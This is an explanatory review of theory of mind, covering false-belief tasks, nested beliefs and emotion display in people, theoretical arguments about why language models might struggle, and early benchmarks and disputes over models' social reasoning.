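# Why neural models struggle with layered reasoning about emotions, intentions and mental attitudes

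## What it takes to infer beliefs, motives and feelings

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to other people and use them to predict what those people will do. When a man pats his pockets at his front door, hardly anyone watching has to work out that he wants his keys and thinks he has them on him. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in an article about chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists took it up to study children, and computer scientists have recently given similar tests to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of them think the models are worse at this kind of inference than their fluent prose suggests. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most authors on the subject reach sceptical conclusions.

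### Beliefs that differ from the facts

Believing, wanting, intending and fearing are mental attitudes, or states of mind directed at something. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) explains this as a state whose content a "that" clause can pick out, as in "Lucy believes that the morning star is above the horizon." The morning star and the evening star are the same planet, but if Lucy has never learned this, she can believe something of one and not of the other. Predicting what she will do therefore requires knowing how she thinks of the planet, not just the facts about it.

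The standard test of this understanding is the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change that the audience has seen. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known version in 1985, adapting an earlier design by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. An experimenter uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, to act out a scene for a child. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble really is. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the marble was at the start, to check whether a child who answers wrongly has lost track of the story.

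Young children consistently give the wrong answer on false-belief tasks, rather than guessing. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies, nearly all of which offered two possible answers, so guessing would yield 50%. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They stayed below chance until about 41 months, reached 50% at 44 months, and were reliably above chance from 48 months. Their performance was the same whether the character was a real person, a doll or a drawing. Children succeed at answering aloud at about four, but infants of 15 months already look longer when an actor searches in a place that does not fit her belief. Psychologists disagree about whether this shows a grasp of belief or, as Low and colleagues argue, a faster and more limited way of tracking what people have seen.

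Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. The order of a question is the number of mental states nested in it. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second order. In *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) used a story in which each order of reasoning gives a different answer. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do this through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. Later, when both children are out, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for it. The correct answer is the drawer, because Ayla thinks Murat didn't see her move the chocolate. A child who says "the toy box" has given Murat's actual belief, which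 answers a first-order question, and a child who says "the TV stand" has given the chocolate's actual location. If the mother had not moved the chocolate, both mistakes would produce the answer "the toy box".

Arslan and colleagues tried this on 72 children aged five and six. The children got 17% of the answers right, and in 65% of the wrong answers they reasoned one order short and named the toy box. That is a poor result for their age, because *Children's understanding of second-order mental states* (2009), a review, puts the first successes on second-order tasks at about five or six. Children usually pass these tasks one to three years after first-order ones. The extra move may have made the story harder to follow.

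Adults also struggle when the nesting gets deep enough. Low and colleagues cite experiments in which just keeping someone else's belief in mind took measurable effort. In a small pilot reported in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who could not reread the stories got about 9% of fourth- and fifth-order questions right.

### Feelings, their causes and their display

Emotions require more inference because they have causes and people can hide them. The triggering event is the external event that sets off the emotion. The internal driver is the belief, goal or concern that makes the event matter to the person. Psychologists call the person's evaluation of the event (how relevant it is, say, or who caused it) an appraisal, and on their account the emotion arises from that appraisal. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social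 Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poor exam result. A student who takes it as proof of personal failure feels sad, while one who takes it as a chance to improve feels determined. Because the same event can lead to either emotion, knowing the trigger isn't enough to predict which one a student will feel.

Emotion regulation means changing what one feels or shows. Li and colleagues define four ways of adjusting what one shows, each by comparing the emotion a person feels with the one they show. In suppression, the person shows the emotion more weakly than they feel it, and in amplification, more strongly. In substitution, they show a different emotion, and in fabrication, they show an emotion when they feel nothing in particular. A broad smile could be an amplification, a substitution or a fabrication, or it could simply match what the person feels.

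All of this can happen in a few seconds at work. Carla tells her colleagues that she has been promoted. Ben, who secretly applied for the same post, smiles and congratulates her. Ana knows that he applied.

| Question | Answer | Order |
|---|---|---|
| What set off Ben's reaction? | Carla's announcement | 0 |
| Why did it matter to him? | He wanted the post himself | 1 |
| What does he feel? | Disappointment, perhaps some envy | 1 |
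| What does he show? | Pleasure at her news | 0 |
| Why does he show it? | He wants Carla to believe that he feels happy for her | 3 |
| What does Carla believe he feels? | Happiness for her | 2 |
| What does Ana think Carla believes he feels? | Probably happiness for her | 3 |

An observer can see or hear only the announcement, the smile and the congratulations. Ben's disappointment must be inferred from his application, because people who apply for a post generally want it and he has just learned that he will not get it. His smile is what Li and colleagues call a substitution, close to their own example of a student who is sad about her result and forces a smile because a rival is present. He may be acting out of courtesy, or to protect his secret, or both. Either way, he wants Carla to believe something about what he feels. That is a third-order case, with three nested mental states, as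 many as in the question about Ana, and it does not require a chain of onlookers.

Carla, like Sally, has a false belief because she lacks a fact. Ana's case is less certain, which is the reason for the "probably" in the table. The story establishes that she knows about the application, but not that she knows it was a secret. If she does, she will expect Carla to take the smile at face value. If she supposes that other people have heard about the application, she may think that Carla sees through it.

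These answers can vary independently. Suppose Ben had never applied. The announcement and the smile would be the same, but his feeling would be different, and Carla's unchanged belief would now be true. Or suppose Carla had heard about the application the day before, without Ana knowing. Ben's feeling would be the same, but Carla would have reason to doubt the smile, and Ana would mistakenly still think Carla was fooled. A reader with only a general impression of the scene, such as that Ben is being gracious, could not tell which answers should change.

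### Language models and how researchers score them

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The software picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions. To measure what a model can do, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. They enter each story and question as text, compare the model's output with the reference, and report an average score. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the options can contain clues to the answer, so You and colleagues relied mainly on open questions. Open answers need a judge, which is often another model. Li and colleagues had a model rate each free-text answer against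 a reference that human annotators had checked.

Scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. With direct prompting, the model answers immediately. With chain of thought, it first writes out intermediate reasoning, often because the prompt includes an instruction such as "think step by step". It then predicts its answer from text that includes this reasoning, with interim results such as "Carla does not know that Ben applied". Developers train reasoning models to write such steps, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results. The steps are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than they appear to be. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can contain invented justifications or rationalise an answer after the fact.

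### Three versions of the claim

In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) grant that newer models solve many standard theory-of-mind tests, but say that the underlying reasoning breaks down under simple changes to a task. They also say that even the best models do significantly worse than people on tests built from conversations, and that models have trouble with higher-order questions and with emotions. They attribute the remaining gaps to the models' architecture, their training and their lack of a body. The newest models they name in support, GPT-4o and o1-mini, date from 2024, so their findings need checking against later models.

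That statement combines claims that could be true or false separately:

- The accuracy claim: models answer questions about other minds less accurately than people do.
- The depth claim: models lose more accuracy than people do as the number of layers grows.
- The shortcut claim: when models answer correctly, they often do so by a shortcut and not by inference about minds.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. If a model scored ten points below people at every order of reasoning, that would support the claim that models are less accurate than people but refute the claim that they fall further behind as reasoning gets deeper. A model might also outscore people on a whole benchmark by using shortcuts.

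Whether models are less accurate than people depends a good deal on what they are asked. Li and colleagues found that people did substantially better than models on videos of social scenes. On *NICE* (2026), a test of social intelligence, the models' answers agreed more closely with expert rankings (an average of 0.751, against 0.704 for the human participants), although people did better on the questions about communication. On *CAREBench* (2026), models did at least as well as human observers at rating how someone appraises an event, but worse at the reasoning behind such appraisals.

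*Social-R1* (2026) refers to sharp drops in models' scores beyond first-level inference, and You and colleagues found that four leading models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones under direct prompting. The people in their pilot also did badly on the deep questions, but they were answering from memory. To show that models lose more accuracy than people as depth increases, researchers have to give both the same questions at each order, under reasonably similar conditions.

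A score alone cannot show whether a model reached its answer by a shortcut. *Social-R1* describes the worry as a susceptibility to shallow statistical cues in place of recursive inference about mental states. In the promotion story, Ben's smile is such a cue. It suggests "happy for her" even to someone who has not thought about either woman, and that is the right answer to the question about Carla and very likely to the one about Ana. You and colleagues describe the same weakness in a fourth-order question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four characters watch the cake being moved, and each knows that the others saw it, the answer is the cake's actual location. People also do better on some questions of this kind, so doing better on them does not by itself distinguish a model from a person. Researchers need a story in which the shortcut and the inference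 lead to different answers, as they do for five-year-olds in the story of the chocolate on the TV stand.

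## Theoretical reasons to expect difficulty

Reasoning about mental states is hard for people as well as machines, because the same behaviour can come from many states of mind and the number of possible nested beliefs grows quickly. Language models may have two further handicaps, because they learn mainly from text and do a fixed amount of computation for each token. Each of these four facts supports an argument that models will struggle, but there are serious replies to all four arguments.

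### Behaviour underdetermines minds

The argument from behaviour runs as follows:

1. An observer sees what people do, not what they think, want or feel.
2. Several different mental states can lead to the same behaviour.
3. An observer who settles on one of them must therefore be relying on background assumptions as well as on the behaviour.
4. A model that lacks the right assumptions, or fails to apply them, will often settle on the wrong one.

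Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put this kind of inference into mathematical form. They start from planning: someone with a goal tends to choose actions that achieve it efficiently, given what they believe. Inverse planning works backwards from the actions to the mental state, using Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | mental state) × P(mental state)

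The term on the left is the probability of a mental state once the observer has seen the behaviour. On the right, the likelihood, P(behaviour | mental state), is the probability that someone in that state would behave this way. The prior, P(mental state), is the probability the observer gave the state beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate state, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

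Suppose Ben smiles when Carla announces her promotion. He must be either disappointed or pleased, and he would smile with probability 0.6 if disappointed and 0.9 if pleased. Ana knows that he applied for the post, so she starts with a probability of 0.7 that he is disappointed. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of a smile gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for disappointment and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for pleasure. After the smile, her probability that he is disappointed is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.27), or about 0.61. Carla does not know that he applied, so she starts at 0.1 and ends at about 0.07.

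The smile lowers Ana's estimate by nine percentage points and Carla's by three. Their estimates are still 54 points apart because one of them knows about the application. Other behaviour, such as silence, would be stronger evidence. Suppose the probability that Ben says nothing for the rest of the meeting is 0.3 if he is disappointed and 0.02 if he is pleased. His silence alone would then raise Carla's estimate from 0.1 to 0.625.

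Ben's smile at Carla is poor evidence partly because he chose it for its effect. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses inverse planning to model how people experience animated characters. Someone who can predict what an audience will infer can also exploit that inference, as Ben does when he smiles.

People are good at inverse planning in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused the animation to ask how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants thought it less likely that the dot was heading for a goal it could have reached more quickly through the gap. The model that best matched their judgements assumed that the dot moved efficiently and occasionally changed goals. A simple rule based only on the latest movement made much the same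 predictions as inverse planning for many paths, so the researchers had to include more complicated paths to tell the two apart. Testing whether a language model is inferring or using a shortcut involves the same problem.

The mazes also left out much of what makes real people hard to read. Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot could see everything, so its beliefs always matched the facts. Real people can be mistaken, so a woman who walks past a café may not want coffee, or may want it but think the café is closed. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) therefore uses a version of inverse planning that infers goals and beliefs together. Emotions add another stage. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) treats emotions as affecting people's actions only through their goals and beliefs, so an observer needs to know or infer those goals and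 beliefs for at least two successive steps. For Ben, the observer would need to know or infer that he wanted the post before the announcement and wanted to look pleased after it.

A more radical version of the argument starts from two explanations of why Ben congratulates Carla. He may want her to be happy and act sensibly on that wish, or he may want her to be miserable and be very bad at getting what he wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot rule out the second explanation. The paper uses the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's preferences into behaviour, and shows that for any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that ignores preferences and always produces that behaviour. Watching for longer would not help,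 because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Reversing both Ben's preferences and his planner, as in the story where he is hopelessly malicious, gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Among the simplest explanations is that Ben has no preferences and just does what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than these absurd ones. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to fall short of getting it.

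But people face the same limit. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, reasoning that people often agree about one another's motives and so must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to do worse than a person unless the model lacks those assumptions. It may well have picked them up, because its training text is full of people saying who was jealous and who was being foolish. A model that learns to make the same judgements takes on the assumptions behind them without having to derive them. The argument is more useful for predicting where both people and models will make mistakes, which should be most common where a visible cue such as a smile conflicts with a background fact such as the application.

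### Nesting multiplies what must be tracked

Everyone in a story can have beliefs about everyone else's beliefs. With n people and k layers, there are n(n−1)^(k−1) chains such as "Ana thinks Carla thinks Ben is happy", because the first thinker can be anyone and each later thinker can be anyone except the one just named. For Ana, Ben and Carla, there are 3 chains at depth one, 6 at depth two and 12 at depth three. For five people, there are 320 at depth four. Each chain could in principle lead to a different answer to the same question, such as where a cake is. On this argument, a reasoner with limited capacity must fail at some depth, and models will reach that depth early.

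This count usually overstates the task's difficulty. If all five people watch the cake move and see each other watching, all 320 chains give the same answer. Each question also concerns only one chain, although a reader who gets the question after the story does not know while reading which chain will matter.

Logicians have studied the problem more exactly using dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for working out how events change what people know and believe. It represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and records which of them each person considers possible. Each event produces a new set of worlds. The table gives some known results. Those for situations without events come from *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019). *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) proves the two that involve events, and the planning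 result is from *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017). "Polynomial time" means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

| Question | Complexity | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Could these statements about one person's beliefs all be true? | NP-complete | A solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case |
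| Could they all be true if they concern two or more people? | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete, though the memory needed stays polynomial |
| Is this statement about beliefs true after these events? | PSPACE-complete | As above |
| Could this statement about beliefs and events be true in any situation? | NEXPTIME-complete | No method can solve every case in polynomial time |
| Can some series of actions bring about this state of belief? | Undecidable, even with two people | No program can solve every case |

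Reading a story and then answering a question about it corresponds to the third row. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) found no evidence that the depth of nesting makes this problem hard. The problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even with a single person and a single layer of belief. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) showed that one version with a single person is PSPACE-hard. Limiting both the number of events and the number of ways each event might have gone makes the problem manageable. If each of u events might have gone in e ways, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at most e^u.

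Deep nesting can even take little computation. Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, use the example of two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy might capture. The first general sends word that he will attack at dawn, the second sends back an acknowledgement, the first acknowledges that, and so on. Every message that arrives adds a layer of "he knows that I know". After ten messages, the general upper bound is 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 worlds, but the generals' situation needs only 12.

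Bolander and Lequen nevertheless see some evidence that depth is the real source of difficulty. They consider a reasoner that never goes beyond a fixed depth, and so can merge any worlds that look the same down to that depth. If the numbers of people and facts are also fixed, the problem becomes tractable, in the sense that the time needed grows polynomially with the rest of the input. They discuss this only informally and leave a proper investigation for later. A problem that is tractable in this sense can still be very large. For two people and one fact, their upper limit on the number of distinct worlds is 32 at depth one and 2^69, or about 600 billion billion, at depth two, though real cases may need far fewer.

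These theorems are about the hardest possible stories, while a benchmark story may have only a dozen events. They also apply equally to people and models. Van de Pol and colleagues warn against confusing computational intractability with cognitive difficulty, since deep nesting could be hard for people simply because working memory is limited. So the theorems do little to support the claim that models lose more accuracy than people as the layers increase.

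A small difference in accuracy at each layer of reasoning can become a large one over several layers. If a model gets each layer right 90% of the time, needs all five layers to be right, and makes independent errors, it will answer correctly 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. At 99% per layer, it would answer correctly 95% of the time.

Errors may not be independent, though. A model that misreads who was in the room may get three layers wrong at once, and when errors cluster like this, more than 59% of its answers come out entirely right. Some errors are also harmless, because neighbouring layers often contain the same belief. But later layers may be harder than earlier ones. At the first-order accuracy that You and colleagues found, 73.5%, independent errors would give 29% accuracy at fourth order, but the models averaged 20.0%.

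### Text leaves the obvious unsaid

Language models learn mostly from text, and writers leave out what their readers already know. Hardly anyone writes that a man who has left the room cannot see what happens there next, although many false-belief tasks depend on this fact. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem in 2013 as "reporting bias", meaning that how often people mention something is a poor guide to how often it happens.

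Reporting bias could distort the priors that inverse planning needs. Suppose 100 people smile and congratulate a colleague, and ten of them are hiding disappointment. Hidden disappointment makes a better story, so writers describe five of those ten cases and only five of the other ninety. Someone who learned from these descriptions would conclude that half of such smiles hide disappointment, when only a tenth do.

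Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, also suggest that GPT-3 did poorly on their tests partly because static text lacks the interaction through which people learn social inference. Training corrects a model only for predicting the wrong word, while a child who misjudges a friend soon finds out. Song and colleagues report a similar argument about basic skills such as working memory and self-control, which people develop by pursuing goals in the physical and social world. People can also consult their own feelings. In the formal scheme of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, an agent that models minds draws on introspection and memory as well as external observations.

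Yet plenty of writing is about what people think and feel, and the author often describes the mental state along with the behaviour. A novelist can say outright that a woman smiled to hide her envy and that her sister saw through it. People describe their quarrels online, and strangers reply with theories about everyone's motives. In this respect, a model learning from text has an easier job than a child who sees only the smile, or someone who sees only dots moving in a maze.

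The objection that models learn only from static text fits the models of 2022 better than later ones, which developers train further with human ratings and reinforcement learning. Still, a reward for a correct program or a well-liked reply is not much like discovering that one has hurt a friend. If reporting bias is a serious handicap, models should do worst on inferences too obvious to write down, such as who could see what, and better on feelings that novelists often describe, such as concealed envy.

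### A fixed amount of computation per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, the network can draw on all the earlier tokens at once through a mechanism called attention. But it cannot carry out a calculation with more successive steps than it has layers unless it writes out intermediate results. Stories describe one change after another, so the argument is that a long enough story will contain more changes than a model can follow before it answers.

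William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC0 if they answer immediately and their numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC0 contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Some problems of tracking a changing situation probably lie outside it. One example is finding the final arrangement of five cups, each hiding a different object, after a long list of instructions such as "swap the first cup with the fourth". Work that David Barrington published in 1989 implies that this problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1. Unless NC1 and TC0 are the same, no transformer of this kind can solve it for lists of every length.

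Chain of thought relaxes the limit, because each token the model writes allows another pass through all the layers, which can use the results so far. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track anything with a fixed number of possible states, including the 120 arrangements of the five cups. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. It still could not solve every case of van de Pol and colleagues' belief-updating problem, unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

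It is doubtful that these theorems matter for ordinary stories. To find where Sally thinks the marble is, a reader needs only the last move she saw. Attention can look that up in a few layers without working through every earlier move. Many nested questions also reduce to a lookup, such as finding the last move that everyone in the chain watched together. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, while test stories are short and large models have dozens of layers. However, the theorems describe only what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting.

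Song and colleagues describe weaknesses that seem more relevant in practice. When a text updates a fact, the earlier version interferes with models' recall of the newer one far more than it does with people's. Some researchers attribute this to attention spreading too thinly on complex tasks, and others to training on next-token prediction, which favours familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. Interference could even raise a model's score on a false-belief task. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally doesn't see her marble being moved out of the basket, so a model that fails to register the move will still answer correctly that she will look there.

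### Noticing that a mental state matters

All of these arguments concern a reasoner who already knows that somebody's belief or feeling is in question. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. The reasoner first chooses a depth of mentalizing, which means deciding whether to think about other minds at all and how many layers to consider. It then works out what the people at that depth believe.

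People have to decide when to reason about other minds, because doing so takes time and effort. When they are cooperating, they can often rely on shared norms instead. Competitors gain more from considering what their opponent expects them to do, since this protects them from deception. People who reason too shallowly can miss another person's bad intentions, while reasoning too deeply can make them suspect a partner who means no harm.

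A wrong answer does not show whether the model ignored a relevant belief or considered it and reasoned badly.

Wagner and colleagues argue that benchmarks mostly test the second step, working out the answer, because their questions make the required depth obvious. To check this, they asked models to name the order of each question in two difficult benchmarks, HiToM and FANToM. GPT-3.5-turbo struggled, GPT-4o-mini did well, and GPT-4o was almost perfect. The models' difficulty with these benchmarks must therefore be mainly in working out the answers. The test does not show that the models would choose the right depth unprompted, since a question such as "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" includes every layer.

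Suppose Ana asks a model to help her plan a party for Carla's promotion. She mentions in passing that Ben applied for the same post, and asks who should give the toast, but doesn't ask how anyone feels. The model could suggest Ben, even if it would correctly describe his feelings about the promotion when asked directly.

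## Early tests of social common sense and false belief

### Motives and reactions in everyday events

*Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks could suggest why people do things and how others react. The researchers collected about 25,000 short phrases, such as "PersonX drops a hint", and had three people annotate each one. For this phrase, annotators wrote that PersonX wanted to communicate something without being rude and would feel sly, and that others might be oblivious, surprised or grateful. The researchers trained small networks on most of the phrases and tested them on the rest. When suggesting intents, the best networks included the annotator's answer in their first ten suggestions about 40% of the time. Nobody measured people in the same way, so the figure does not show how far behind them the networks were.

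*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to 877,000 inferences about causes and effects, such as "if X pays Y a compliment, Y will feel flattered". Human judges accepted about 48% of the best network's inferences about new events, compared with 86% of those written by people. The network did much worse on other people than on the person acting. Judges accepted 71% of its inferences about the actor's feelings (people scored 95%), but only 36% of those about other people's feelings (people scored 86%). The comparison is a little unfair to the network because it had to produce ten inferences every time, while people could write fewer. By 2022, researchers were using OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate such inferences.

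*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) followed with 37,588 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. In one, Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the task is to choose how Alex would feel.

- They need to practice more
- Ashamed
- Boastful

The right answer is "boastful". BERT-large, a Google model that the researchers had trained on 33,000 of the questions, chose an answer that suits Aubrey. It scored 64.5% overall, and people scored 84.4%.

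The researchers took some of the wrong answers from people who were answering a different question about the same event, so that models couldn't identify wrong answers by their style. This only partly worked. BERT-large still got 45.5% right when it was given the three options without the story or the question, compared with 33.3% for guessing. By 2021, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues had trained a network that got 83% right, almost as many as people did. Both models had been trained on thousands of questions from the same collection, so the newer one could also have learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

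### GPT-3 and the ToMi stories

GPT-3 needed no such training, because users could put a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 was given up to 35 examples and reached 55% on SocialIQa, more than 30 points below people. It again did worse on the less prominent people in a story. In one story, Aubrey spent the summer babysitting Tracy's children for extra money. GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation, but that is what Aubrey would want, and Tracy would more likely want to thank Aubrey.

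The second test, ToMi, consists of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel introduced it in 2019. GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of factual questions, such as where the object really was. On questions about what a character thought, it scored 60% at best, even though each question had only two possible answers. Sap and colleagues found that it tended to name the object's latest location, much as three-year-olds do. Researchers who later audited ToMi found flaws in its second-order questions, but GPT-3 also failed on simple first-order ones.

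Sap and colleagues regarded both tests as necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind. A model could pass them by exploiting patterns in the questions, which makes a low score stronger evidence that a model lacks theory of mind. They also doubted that larger models would do much better, since the largest GPT-3 scored only slightly higher than the smaller versions. The evidence for this was already mixed. Google's PaLM had scored 73% on SocialIQa that year, and within months GPT-4 was doing well on false-belief stories.

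### Kosinski's experiments and the transparent bag

In 2023, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. The final version of his study, published in 2024, tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks. Some used the Sally-Anne plot and others used a container with a misleading label. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so the model should infer that she believes it contains chocolate.

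Kosinski used several controls against shortcuts:

- A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch, so that models could not have memorised them.
- Each false-belief story came with three closely matched stories in which the character knows the truth. A model that always trusts the label, or always names the original location, gets these wrong.
- All four stories also had a reversed version, with the popcorn and the chocolate exchanged. This catches a model that gives the more familiar answer, for example by assuming that forks are in the kitchen.
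- A model earned credit for a task only if it got all eight stories right. Someone guessing between two answers would manage this about once in 256 attempts.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and older models solved none. According to Kosinski, either the tests are valid and these models have theory of mind, or the models do not have it and psychologists must rethink the tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) takes this dilemma from a summary by Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University.

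Ullman replied in February 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In his best-known example, the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam relies on the label in the original story because she can't see inside the bag. Now she can see the popcorn, so the answer should change from chocolate to popcorn. This tests whether a model infers Sam's belief or just repeats the label. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

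The two men's results for GPT-3.5 are closer than the dispute suggests. Under Kosinski's final scoring, which required correct answers on the control stories too, GPT-3.5 also usually failed. It remained unclear whether GPT-4 was different.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. *ToMBench* (2024) explains the comparison as a claim that models rely on accidental correlations. Shapira's team found that models that had passed the standard stories, including GPT-4, often failed on altered ones. In one story, a hard drive labelled "video files" holds only audio files. A new engineer is about to read the label when her boss tells her that the drive contains audio and that she should ignore the label. These tests predate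 reasoning models, which other researchers have since tried on altered stories.

### Is a transparent bag a test of physics?

A model might fail Ullman's story because it lacks the physical common sense to understand transparency. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes evidence for this from Pi and colleagues (2025), who analysed models' errors on the altered stories. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out the physical implications, for example that Sam can see what is in the bag. On this view, the models could reason from what Sam saw to what she believed, but did not realise that she could see the popcorn.

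This explains only some of the failures. The altered story already says that the bag is transparent, "so you can see what is inside", so a reader doesn't need to know anything about plastic, only to apply the sentence to Sam. Most definitions of theory of mind also include working out what a person can see, and the Sally-Anne test depends on that step, so spelling it out makes the task easier for that reason too. The objection also doesn't apply to the hard drive story, where the engineer learns the truth from her boss.

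Altered stories also have other faults. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the hard-drive story describes the label as confusing, which primes readers to expect someone to be confused. Some versions of the popcorn story add that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents of the bag. No one watching the scene would need to be told this, so a reader may take it as a hint that she must rely on the label. James Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals, although models did worse still. The alterations therefore show a difference between people and the models of the time, but a smaller one than if people had handled the changes easily.

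### Faux pas and the cost of caution

Strachan's team also made the most thorough early comparison of models with people, using five kinds of test and 1,907 human participants. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, hints (such as a request phrased as a remark) and stories about misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann report that it also outscored people on irony, but Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, list irony among its remaining difficulties.

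GPT-4 had probably seen these standard tests in training. On the newly written questions of *ToMBench*, it scored about ten points lower than people. Scores for the same test also varied between laboratories. Strachan's team found that GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on understanding hints, while Brunet-Gouet and colleagues (2024) found that it scored about 67%, below the usual adult score of roughly 80%.

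GPT-4's one clear failure in Strachan's study was on faux pas, where someone says something awkward without meaning to. In an example from Holl-Etten and colleagues, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and has told Sarah not to mention it. The day before, Sarah spills coffee on a dress in front of Helen and says she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The test asks whether anyone said something awkward, who it was, and whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise. The last question matters most because Sarah's remark is a faux pas only if she had forgotten.

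People answered this kind of question correctly about 90% of the time and GPT-4 about 60%. GPT-4 usually recognised that the remark could upset someone, but would not commit to saying whether the speaker had realised this. Its caution was technically justified, because the story never says that Sarah forgot, and she might have spoiled the surprise on purpose. But that is much less likely, and the scoring counted "the story does not say" as a wrong answer. A model that cannot infer what Sarah was thinking can therefore get the same score as one that infers it but does not commit to an answer.

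To tell them apart, Strachan's team asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. GPT-4 then did very well, which suggests it had been making the inference all along. Accepting hedged answers to the original question had raised its score only slightly, so the wording of the question made the difference.

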